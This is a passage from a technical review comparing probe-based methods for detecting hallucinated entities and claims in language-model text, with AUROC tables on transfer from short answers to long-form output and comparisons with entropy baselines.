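Real token scores are correlated because neighbouring hidden states share almost all of their context, so the chances in the table are on the high side. If the tokens in a span always crossed the threshold together, the chance would stay at 5% for any length. If five tokens behaved like two independent ones, it would be 10%. The labels are correlated too. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers checked against source passages, a token is hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated token and 0.6% of the time after a correct one.

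Training on long texts probably reduces the problem further, because the span-max loss penalises the highest-scoring token in every correct span, including the long ones. A short-answer probe trained on one token per answer lacks this correction, so length could have a much stronger effect if someone applies the probe to every token of a long text and takes the maximum.

Length can also make a probe look better than it is when a span's score is its highest token score. Suppose a probe gave every token an independent random score, and all the hallucinated spans had 13 tokens while all the correct ones had five. The highest of the 18 scores in a pair of spans would fall in the hallucinated one 13 times out of 18, so the probe would have an AUROC of 0.72 without any information about truth. In real data, span lengths overlap and token scores are correlated, so the effect would be smaller. But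 the longest spans in Obeso and colleagues' data often come from relational errors, so some of the measured AUROC could reflect length. Comparing hallucinated and correct spans of the same length would help check this.

### Finding the spans with another probe

Span-max requires the start and end of each entity. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, these boundaries came from Claude's annotations, which a system doesn't have when it checks a new text. The system can still flag individual tokens, as in the SimpleQA experiment, but it can't give one score per entity without some way of finding the entities.

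Prasad and colleagues solve this with a localisation probe, which predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. In "shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", the probe should predict yes at "Prize", the first "in" and "Physics", and no at the second "in", because the entity has ended. This also separates adjacent entities, which would be merged if each token were only labelled "entity" or "not entity". The probe is a small four-layer transformer that uses hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 3 12B and has a window of 256 tokens.

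A separate classification probe then scores the whole entity. Instead of taking the maximum, it uses attention pooling, a weighted average in which the probe learns the weights. It converts each hidden state in the span into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and compares the key with a learned list q, called the query:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

pooled = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the query. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and a final linear layer and a sigmoid turn the pooled numbers into a score. The probe has 16 of these queries and uses hidden states from layers 20 and 30. The probe can learn to give "02" most of the weight in "born in 2002", much as span-max would. But adding an ordinary token doesn't automatically raise the score, because that token also takes up some of the weight.

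The method adds little delay, since the system only has to wait until an entity has ended. It doesn't need another language model while running, and the hidden states still reflect the prompt and everything written so far. The main drawback is that errors can build up. If the localisation probe misses an entity, the classification probe never scores it, and if it cuts an entity short, it may leave out the wrong token.

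The classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. Prasad and colleagues then ran the two probes together, without Gemini and with a cut-off of 0.7, on texts by a version of Gemma that they had trained further with probe scores. On unaltered texts, 88% of the flagged entities were hallucinations, and the system caught 61% of all hallucinations. When the system inserted corrections as the model wrote, these figures fell to 85% and 56%.

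The extra training of Gemma does not explain the misses, because they also occur with the original model. Its counts work out at about 11 of 17.5 hallucinations caught per text, or 62%, with about 1.2 false alarms. The localisation probe can't account for all the misses either, because a classifier with a cut-off of 0.7 would miss some hallucinations even with perfect boundaries. The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't measure how many, because AUROC isn't calculated at a single cut-off. The labels are also narrower than those of Obeso and colleagues, since only entities marked "Not Supported" count as hallucinated, not those with insufficient information.

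### Rewriting the claim and scoring its last token

Han and colleagues score each rewritten claim from the hidden state of a single token, recorded while a language model reads only that claim. In one example, a model wrote a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin, and the helper model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the claim "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences." The probe gave this false claim a 48% chance of being true, which is a hallucination score of 0.52.

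The choice of token matters a great deal. On validation claims from Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROC at each position was:

- first token: 0.55
- second-last token: 0.77
- last token: 0.80

The first token does badly because its hidden state can't depend on later words, whereas the last token, normally a full stop, comes after the entire claim. Han and colleagues think it also helps that every claim is a complete sentence that ends in the same way, so differences in form don't interfere with the probe. The type of classifier made little difference. They tried logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on single layers and on groups of five, and the best AUROC for each version was between 0.79 and 0.80.

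The main test was harder because it switched from LongFact topics to biographies and used a different grader. Han and colleagues still call these results "in-domain" because each probe scored text from its own model. They also tested the probes on biographies written by GPT-4o-mini. Its hidden states are not public, so they passed its claims through the Llama models.

| Model that supplies the hidden states | AUROC on its own biographies | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's biographies |
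|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Model size probably matters more than the middle column suggests. On its own biographies, the largest model does only 0.03 better than the smallest despite having 135 times as many parameters, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each model wrote different biographies. On the GPT-4o-mini claims, which all four probes scored, the gap is 0.08.

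How well a probe transfers also depends on which dataset it was trained on. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on LongFact claims had an AUROC of 0.80 on validation claims and 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.86 on biographies but only 0.71 on LongFact. Biographies contain a narrower range of claims, which may make them easier to learn but less useful for training probes that transfer to other text.

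### Judging isolated statements is a different transfer problem

Rewriting removes most of what makes a long text different from a short answer. The hidden states in a long reply can carry traces of earlier mistakes, and a short-answer probe was not trained on such states. After rewriting, the model receives only a single sentence, so a claim gets the same score regardless of where it appeared in the text or how accurate the surrounding text was.

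The task is then close to Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 task, in which models read separate true and false statements. Han and colleagues test whether a probe transfers from claims on one set of topics to claims on another. They don't test whether a probe trained on short answers works on the hidden states of a long text, because their probe never uses those states.

A probe can also score text written by a different model. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B ranked claims written by the 405B model with an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as the 405B model's own probe. So the useful signal seems to be how a model represents the truth of a claim it reads, and it need not include anything specific to the moment of writing. Obeso and colleagues found something similar for entities scored within the original text. When they ran one model's text through another model and its probe, AUROC was typically within 0.02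 to 0.04 of the result for the probe's own model.

Rewriting each question and its answer as a sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford," might make short-answer training more useful. This would remove most of the difference in form between the training items and the test claims, though differences in subject and difficulty would remain. Han and colleagues trained on claims from long texts, so their results don't show whether this would help.

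When a claim is scored without its context, false sentences earlier in the text can't affect its score. Relational errors also get their own score. The claim that the Curies met in Vienna, for example, is scored as a whole, so no one has to decide which word is wrong. But Han and colleagues list as a limitation that their method treats each claim separately and so ignores how claims depend on each other. If the probe gives a high score to the claim that Marie Curie moved to Vienna, every claim that depends on it should score higher too.

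The helper model can also introduce errors, because the probe scores the sentence that the helper wrote, which may not match the original text. For example, the helper might rewrite "There she met Pierre Curie" as "She met Pierre Curie in Paris", taking the city from its training data instead of the text. The claim would then be true even if the text had placed the meeting elsewhere, and the probe could not catch the error. Each claim also needs its own pass through a model, though this takes much less compute than drawing many samples.

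| | Span-max | Localisation and classification probes | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score available | at each token | just after the entity ends | after the helper has rewritten the text |
| Context behind the score | prompt and text so far | prompt and text so far | the claim alone |
| Format of the item | varies | varies | always a full sentence |
| Source of the items during use | none, unless another system marks spans | localisation probe | helper model |
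| Effect of item length | longer spans tend to score higher | no automatic rise | one token, whatever the length |

### More complex probes

Several groups have kept the token-level approach but replaced the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues themselves added low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights inside the language model, and trained them together with the probe. This raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89 on LongFact replies by Llama 3.1 8B, but the adapters also changed the model's writing. Without a penalty for such changes, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Penalizing differences between the two models' word probabilities raised this to 53%, and AUROC stayed at 0.89.

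*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) kept the language model frozen and used a small neural network as the probe. Its loss uses a weighted combination of the token scores in a span instead of only the maximum. Compared with a linear probe, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on the medical questions of HealthBench. These figures are for tokens, so they aren't comparable with Obeso and colleagues' figures for entities. On LongFact, the gain was also small at a useful cut-off of 10% false alarms, where the network detected 70% of hallucinated tokens and the linear probe 69%. The span part of the loss seems to matter most at such cut-offs, since removing it lowered AUROC by only 0.01 but recall by 17 percentage points.

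*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) scores claims with a small transformer that takes the language model's attention maps as input. These maps record how much each token draws on earlier ones. The transformer outperformed other trained and untrained methods, both on prompts similar to its training data and on different ones.

Other designs try to find exactly where a hallucination starts and ends. *CORTEX* (2026), built for answers based on retrieved documents, smooths the token scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) labels each token as the beginning, inside or outside of a hallucinated span. It adds a conditional random field, a layer that scores the whole sequence of labels and can rule out impossible sequences, such as an "inside" with no "beginning" before it. On text from SmolLM2,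 a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the layer raised precision on beginnings from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24.

A plain neural network that scored each token separately did about as well overall in that test, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.39. Gupta and Buscaldi attribute this to hidden states already containing information about earlier tokens, which leaves less for a sequence model to add. They tested only question answering, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and one training run per design, and left long-form text to future work.

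## How well do probes trained on short answers rank claims in long texts?

Obeso et al. and Srey et al. each trained probes on short answers and tested them on items inside long texts. These probes usually rank items better than guessing but worse than probes trained on similar long texts. They seem to do no better than the entropy of the model's word probabilities, which requires no training or labels.

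### How hard is the long-text test?

A transferred probe's score means little without some idea of how difficult the test is. The main results of Obeso and colleagues provide this, because they come from probes that had seen both kinds of text. The training data consisted of about 22,000 long replies and 3,000 trivia answers from five models. Obeso and colleagues compared these probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty:

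- Perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote.
- Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens.
- Semantic entropy is the scatter in meaning among sampled answers. For an entity in a long text, the samples are ten new continuations from the point just before the entity.

An entity's perplexity or entropy is the highest value among its tokens, as in span-max. The table gives the AUROC for the two Llama models, with recall in brackets. Recall here is the share of hallucinated entities that a method flags at the cut-off where it flags 10% of the correct ones.

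| Method | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 (36%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.90 (75%) | 0.81 (50%) |
| Entropy | 0.74 (29%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.94 (86%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 (27%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Linear probe | 0.85 (59%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.92 (76%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.89 (68%) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.97 (91%) | 0.98 (95%) |

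Every method does worse on LongFact than on TriviaQA, including the three that involve no training. On the 8B model, the AUROC for entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.74, while the linear probe's falls by only 0.06. Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether they had hallucinated, which gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long texts. Some of the difference comes from the lack of borderline questions in the TriviaQA set.

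A short-answer probe would probably score lower on LongFact than on TriviaQA even if it transferred perfectly. To measure how much performance the probe loses in transfer, one has to compare it with a probe trained on long-form text, testing both on the same long texts.

In the table, probes also compare better with uncertainty measures on long texts than on short answers. For the 8B model, plain entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, but the same probe scores about 0.09 higher than the best uncertainty measure on LongFact.

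### From trivia to LongFact

To test transfer, Obeso and colleagues trained one set of linear probes only on TriviaQA answers and another only on long texts, all with Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of training examples, used three random seeds for each setup, and tested both sets of probes on both short answers and long texts.

On LongFact, the short-answer probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than the long-form probes at every training-set size. Training on more trivia questions improved the short-answer probes, but the long-form probes also improved with more data. On TriviaQA, the long-form probes scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on that dataset.

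This asymmetry is the main argument for paying for long-form labels, but it may be smaller than it looks, because the same proportional increase in errors lowers AUROC less when the score starts high. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.92 on TriviaQA means that it puts 8% of pairs in the wrong order. Losing 0.05 would raise that to 13%. On LongFact, a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 would raise it from 15% to 25%. In both cases the number of wrongly ordered pairs grows by about two thirds. The actual loss on TriviaQA was below 0.05, so the long-form probes probably do transfer better.

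### Do the transferred probes still beat entropy?

Obeso and colleagues compare the short-answer probes only with the long-form probes, not with the uncertainty measures, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how the short-answer probes scored. The main linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85 on LongFact. For three other models, linear probes trained on only 2,000 long texts scored between 0.82 and 0.85. If the long-form probes in the transfer experiment scored in the same range, the short-answer probes scored about 0.72 to 0.75.

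That is no better than perplexity (0.76) or entropy (0.74), and at most slightly better than semantic entropy (0.72). So for this model, a probe trained on trivia probably adds little information beyond the word probabilities. The result could be different for Llama 3.3 70B, where the uncertainty measures are weaker and the linear probe is stronger. If a transferred probe lost 0.10 there, it would score 0.77, still ahead of entropy at 0.71. But Obeso and colleagues ran the transfer experiment only on the smaller model.

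In a long reply with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities raises eight false alarms. At the 8B model's recall rates for such a cut-off, the linear probe trained on both short answers and long texts would find about 12 of the 20 errors, and perplexity would find about seven. A short-answer probe with an AUROC close to perplexity's would probably find about seven as well.

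### What the gap of 0.10 includes

Both sets of probes used the same language model, type of classifier and training procedure, but their training texts differed in more than length.

The trivia questions covered different topics from the LongFact prompts. Obeso and colleagues also sampled the TriviaQA answers at a temperature of 1.0, at which the model quite often picks less likely words, but sampled the long texts at 0.1, at which it nearly always picks the most likely one. The trivia set was balanced and filtered, so it had none of the borderline facts that are common in long texts.

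The labels also follow different standards. In the long texts, Claude marked a claim as hallucinated if it couldn't confirm it, while the trivia labels come from an answer key. A long-form probe can learn Claude's standard from its training data. It can then get credit on the LongFact test for giving high scores to obscure but true names, because Claude labeled that test too. A short-answer probe can't learn this standard from its own training data, so some of its apparent loss may come from the difference in what counts as a hallucination.

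The comparison uses equal numbers of examples, but a long reply contains many labelled entities while a trivia answer contains one, so the long-form probes had many more labels to learn from. This probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because Srey and colleagues found that short-answer probes gain little beyond a few hundred labelled answers. However, trivia labels are so cheap that a developer could collect far more of them for the same money, and the experiment doesn't show how much the extra labels would help.

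### From seven benchmarks to 500 long answers

Srey and colleagues trained their probes on a wider mix of short answers, pooling about 7,000 responses from seven benchmarks. These include yes/no and multiple-choice questions, TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions. The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. The topics form nine domains because people are split into two sets of biographies. Each domain yielded about 540 to 980 atomic claims per model.

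They tested four kinds of input to a linear probe. One was the raw hidden state of the last token at the last layer. The other three condense the model's internal signals into fewer numbers, and Srey and colleagues chose them because they had held up better than raw hidden states when a probe moved from one benchmark to another:

- The lookback ratio is calculated for each attention head, a component that controls how much a token draws on the tokens before it. It is the average attention to the prompt, divided by the sum of that and the average attention to the text written so far.
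- Layer top-m probabilities come from converting the hidden state at every layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does only at the last layer. The probe receives the ten highest probabilities from each layer, or 320 numbers for a model with 32 layers.
- Internal variance consists of only three numbers. Two of them describe how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the word probabilities.

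One of the two layer measures in internal variance is the circular variance:

V = 1 − ‖ (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ hₗ/‖hₗ‖ ‖

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the tokens, and the sum runs over the model's L layers and its initial input representation. Dividing by the length ‖hₗ‖ keeps only the direction. If the hidden states at all layers point the same way, V is 0. If there are two hidden states at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so V is 0.29. A linear probe on internal variance fits three weights and an intercept, while a linear probe on a raw hidden state fits thousands of weights.

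The next table gives the average AUROC over eight domains. The average leaves out one set of biographies, which Srey and colleagues used to train the comparison probes. The "average of three probes" is the mean score of the probes on the lookback ratio, layer top-m probabilities and internal variance.

| Method | Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
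| Lookback ratio | short answers | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Layer top-m probabilities | short answers | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Internal variance | short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average of three probes | short answers | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Raw hidden state | biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance | biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | none | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
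| Semantic entropy | none | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Many of the differences are too small to matter, given standard errors of about 0.01. Probes trained on the raw hidden state, the usual input, rank claims in long texts only slightly better than guessing. The condensed inputs do better for Qwen, but none of them is best for all three models. The lookback ratio is the least consistent across models, as it is useful for Llama but slightly worse than guessing for Gemma.

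These results are about ranking only. Srey and colleagues measured ECE when probes moved between benchmarks, but not on the claims from long texts.

Scores also vary a lot between domains. For Qwen, the probe on layer top-m probabilities ranges from 0.62 on events to 0.80 on films. Some of this variation is noise, because some domains have very few false claims. Only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were labelled false, and the standard error there is around 0.05.

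A transferred probe can catch false claims in long texts. When asked who invented WiFi, Qwen named a "Victor W. Grantham", supposedly a researcher at Hewlett-Packard. The short-answer probe on layer top-m probabilities gave the Hewlett-Packard claim a hallucination score of 1.00, while a probe trained on the raw hidden states of biography claims gave it 0.00. But the short-answer probe can also be badly wrong, as when it gave 0.88 to Gemma's correct statement that the pyramid complex at Giza dates from the Fourth Dynasty.

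### Against a few labels from long texts

The comparison probes, which were trained on biography claims, need only a modest number of labels to outperform the short-answer probes on biographies. With Qwen, a linear probe on raw hidden states scored 0.65 after training on 64 biography claims, 0.72 after 128 and 0.78 after 256. A short-answer probe on the same kind of input scored 0.55, and the best short-answer method of any kind scored 0.74.

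The advantage mostly disappears when the topic changes. On the other eight domains, the same three biography probes averaged 0.58, 0.61 and 0.62, below the 0.69 of the short-answer probe on layer top-m probabilities. So for this model, training on 7,000 short answers with the right input worked better for claims about cities or films than training on 256 claims about people.

The choice of training data can make almost no difference for internal variance. With Llama, the probe trained on biography claims and the one trained on short answers both scored about 0.77 on the biographies and 0.66 elsewhere. One would expect this from a probe with only three weights, since most of the information it uses is already in the three numbers it weights.

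### Against entropy and sampling

Srey and colleagues conclude that short-answer probes can compete with methods that sample several answers, including semantic entropy. Averaged over the three models in the table, the combined short-answer probe has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for Eigenscore, which also relies on repeated sampling. A probe also takes much less compute to run than either sampling method.

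But plain entropy also scores 0.65 and takes just as little compute. Its scores are especially close to those of the short-answer probe on internal variance. The two differ by no more than 0.002 for Qwen and Llama, and entropy is 0.015 ahead for Gemma. Since entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, much of what this probe carries over from short answers to long texts may be entropy.

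Label errors could be masking a real advantage, since they push all AUROCs towards 0.5 and the LLM judge had no reference evidence for the eight domains in the table. The judge did have evidence for the remaining set, which consists of biographies. On that set, internal variance beat entropy for all three models, but by at most 0.02, which is about one standard error.

Entropy may not be a dependable standard for comparison. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025), output probability and entropy did not reliably beat guessing at separating correct from incorrect claims in long texts, whereas Obeso and colleagues got scores of 0.71 to 0.76 from the same kinds of measure. One possible reason for the difference is that an uncertain token stands out when a method takes the highest value in a short entity, but can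 disappear in an average over a whole claim.

Srey and colleagues also had one model read another's text. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B, the combined short-answer probe reached 0.69, compared with 0.67 using Qwen3-8B's own signals. The result depended on the reader, falling to 0.62 with Gemma.

### Why the two gaps differ

The two experiments differ in nearly every part of their design:

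| | TriviaQA to LongFact | Seven benchmarks to nine domains |
|---|---|---|
| Item to score | entity span | atomic claim |
| Input to the probe | raw hidden states, highest token score | raw hidden state of the last token, or condensed signals |
| Short training data | trivia, without borderline questions, half of the answers wrong | factual, yes/no and multiple-choice questions, with the models' own error rates |
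| Long-form comparison probe | trained on LongFact texts on many topics | trained on claims from short biographies |
| Labels for the long texts | Claude with web search | LLM judge, mostly without evidence |
| Loss with raw hidden states | about 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.23 on the same biographies, 0.01 to 0.04 elsewhere |

In the bottom row, the loss is the difference between a short-answer probe and a long-form probe with the same kind of input. On the right, it shrinks from as much as 0.23 to almost nothing when the probes are tested on domains other than biographies. The short-answer probe's score hardly changes (with Qwen, for example, it is 0.55 on the biographies and 0.58 on the other domains). The loss shrinks because most of the long-form probe's advantage disappears when the test covers different kinds of subjects from its training texts.

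The loss from transfer depends heavily on which probe the short-answer probe is compared with. Obeso and colleagues used long-form probes trained on a broad set of topics and tested them on the same family of prompts. Their gap of 0.10 is therefore a fair estimate of what a developer loses by not labelling texts like those the probe will be used on. It is less informative for a developer whose users ask about topics the labelled texts don't cover.

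With raw hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, the short-answer probes score roughly 0.72 to 0.75 on LongFact by the estimate above, but only 0.55 on the claims of Srey and colleagues. Entropy's score for the same model also falls, from 0.74 to 0.66, so part of the gap is probably because the claims are harder to rank or their labels are less accurate. The rest could come from reading one token at the last layer instead of every token in an entity, or from the yes/no and multiple-choice questions in the training data. Neither experiment varies these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

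Both tests probably include the text surrounding each claim. Obeso and colleagues scored each entity where it appears in the text. Srey and colleagues tied every claim to a quote from the passage, which suggests that they also took their signals from the passage. Han and colleagues instead gave the model each rewritten claim on its own. Nobody has yet used the same short-answer probe to compare these two approaches.

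Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found worse transfer in a larger comparison, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, and on datasets with longer answers, nearly all of them performed close to chance when trained on other datasets. However, the researchers graded each answer or summary as a whole, so the probes didn't have to identify which claims in a text were false.

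## Why is accuracy lost, and why do studies disagree about how much?

Studies give very different estimates of how much accuracy a probe loses on unfamiliar text. For Obeso and colleagues, training on TriviaQA instead of long texts cost about 0.10 AUROC on LongFact. Stacey and colleagues found that nearly every probe dropped to about chance on longer outputs. There are several possible causes, and they can overlap:

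- The direction in the hidden states that separates true from false may change from one kind of text to another.
- The probe may have learned to recognise the format of a task.
- The most informative token may be in a different place.
- The training data may have been too narrow or too clean.

The way a study grades outputs matters as well, because it can change the measured loss without any change in the probe.

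### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a collection of training and test sets for measuring how well probes perform on increasingly unfamiliar data. Three of the six test datasets, SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, have answers of about two words. The other three, PubmedQA (biomedical questions) and the news summary datasets XSum and CNN/DailyMail, have answers that average 37.5 words. They train every probe on 1,800 examples, so only the source of the examples varies.

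The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, which tracks how the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as one discards the riskiest-looking ones first:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random)/(A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under the curve of average quality against the share discarded. A PRR of 1 means the probe orders the outputs perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random. When outputs are either right or wrong, PRR is roughly 2 × AUROC − 1, so a PRR of 0.32 is comparable to an AUROC of about 0.66.

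The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The network takes the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over all output tokens.

| Training data | Example: probe tested on TriviaQA | PRR, short outputs | PRR, long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 TriviaQA answers | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 200 examples from each | 0.46 | 0.03 |
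| One other dataset, same task | 1,800 answers to medical questions | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three sets of summaries | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 summaries of dialogues | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On long outputs, changing the training data lowers the probe's score from a modest 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, or very roughly from an AUROC of 0.66 to between 0.52 and 0.56. On short outputs, the probe keeps about half of its performance. But the probability that the model gave to its own answer scores 0.57 on short outputs without any training, so a developer with no labels from the right dataset would do better to use that probability instead of the probe. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off method builds on this by relying more on word probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. On long outputs, the model's probability for its own answer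 scores −0.01.

The long-output column mixes directions of transfer. For the news summaries, "different task" means training on questions, most of which have short answers, while for PubmedQA it means training on summaries. The cases closest to short-to-long transfer gave 0.12 on XSum and 0.05 on CNN/DailyMail. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings change topic, length and difficulty together, so the table shows how much performance a probe loses but not why.

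### The signal remains, but its direction changes

The hidden states for long outputs may contain less information about errors, which may explain why even a probe trained on the same dataset reaches only 0.32. Less information can't explain the further fall when the probe is trained on a different dataset. Linear probes still work when Stacey and colleagues train and test them on each dataset separately, so the hidden states contain information about errors that a probe trained elsewhere doesn't detect.

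To see what changes, they reduced each hidden state to two numbers, chosen to predict the quality of the outputs in the training data, and measured how well the resulting predictions ranked the test outputs. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation was 0.54 after fitting on TriviaQA itself and 0.26 after fitting on nine other datasets. On PubmedQA, it fell from 0.35 to −0.07. The model that scored −0.07 had a correlation of 0.62 on its own training data, so it had found a strong pattern there that did not hold in PubmedQA.

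A simple model shows what a change of direction would do to a linear probe. Suppose the hidden states of true and false items form two round clouds of equal spread. The probe measures the distance between the clouds along its own direction w. If w is at an angle θ to the line joining the centres of the clouds, that distance shrinks by a factor of cos θ, and

AUROC = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(A))

Here A is the AUROC of the best possible direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.85, the probe's AUROC is 0.82 at 30 degrees from that direction, 0.70 at 60 and 0.50 at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, the probe tends to rank true items as riskier than false ones.

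In this model, the loss of 0.10 on LongFact corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees between the two directions. They are still much closer than two random directions would be, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. Real hidden states don't form round clouds, so the angle is only an illustration, but it shows how a probe can lose much of its accuracy even when the new text contains as much information as before.

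Srey and colleagues found more direct evidence that the relation can reverse. Some of their probes take a single number as input, such as the circular variance of the hidden states across layers. For ranking, such a probe can learn only whether a high value means more risk or less. On the same test set, probes trained on different sources sometimes produced nearly opposite rankings. A probe trained on entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.42 when the type of question changed, and a probe with one input can do worse than guessing only if it has learned the wrong direction. They attribute the reversals to unreliable estimates of the direction for single numbers of this kind.

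The direction that a probe learns can combine truth with anything else that correlated with errors in its training data, so these results don't establish that the model represents truth differently in different texts. For example, an LLM judge gave no credit to 35% of the TriviaQA answers but to only 4% of the SciQ answers. A probe trained on a mixture of datasets can therefore lower its loss just by detecting which dataset an answer came from. Some of the correlation of 0.62 may come from detecting the dataset, which would be useless within PubmedQA, where every answer has the same source.

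### Recognising the task instead of the error

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this in RAGTruth, the dataset of answers checked against source material. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). Among Llama 2 7B's test responses, 82% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

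Dubanowska and colleagues tried a naive rule that flags every business description and nothing else. With equal numbers of the three tasks, the descriptions make up 82/(82 + 35 + 34), or 54%, of the hallucinated responses and 18/(18 + 65 + 66), or 12%, of the correct ones. For a yes/no rule, that gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70 on the same data, and Kossen and colleagues' entropy probe scored 0.71. ReDeEP, a more complex method that uses the model's attention, scored 0.73 to 0.75. A linear probe on the last token reached an AUROC of 1.0 at detecting whether a prompt contained JSON, so this cue is easy to find in the hidden states. A probe trained on all three tasks could get most of its apparent performance from the cue without detecting any errors.

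Some signal remains after this correction. A plain logistic regression scored an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole dataset and between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained on one task and tested on another, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on RAGTruth also scored about 0.5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

The hallucinations in RAGTruth are departures from a source, and the labels cover whole responses, so these figures don't predict how well a trivia probe will rank entities in a biography. However, long texts probably contain similar cues. In *HalluEntity*, for example, numbers are hallucinated far more often than prepositions. One way to check a long-form probe is to compare it with a rule that uses only each entity's type and the kind of prompt.

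To measure how much question format matters, Srey and colleagues sorted their seven benchmarks into three groups: factual, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-8B when a linear probe trained on one dataset is tested on another in the same group, and on one in a different group.

| Input to the probe | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
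| Raw hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Raw hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Layer top-m probabilities | 0.68 | 0.55 |

A probe trained on raw hidden states does well on a new dataset if the format stays the same, but its score drops by 0.16 to 0.19 when the format changes. We would expect this drop if the probe had learned features of the format. The last token of a multiple-choice answer is a letter, while the last token of a trivia answer may be part of a name, so a direction that works for one may not work for the other.

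Internal variance loses only about 0.01. It consists of three numbers, none of which directly encodes what the answer is about or how it is phrased, so the probe can learn little besides how settled the model's computation was. On datasets of the same format, it performs slightly worse than raw hidden states.

Condensing the signals doesn't always help. Srey and colleagues used the lookback ratio and layer top-m probabilities in their long-form test as inputs suited to transfer, but here both did worse than raw hidden states on a different format. With Gemma 3 12B, the inputs ranked in a substantially different order, although raw hidden states again lost much of their advantage. On long texts, internal variance did only about as well as untrained entropy, so success across formats doesn't guarantee success on long texts.

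### The layer and the token

Stacey and colleagues also varied where the probe takes its input from. The next table gives PRR averaged over six language models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of the output's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
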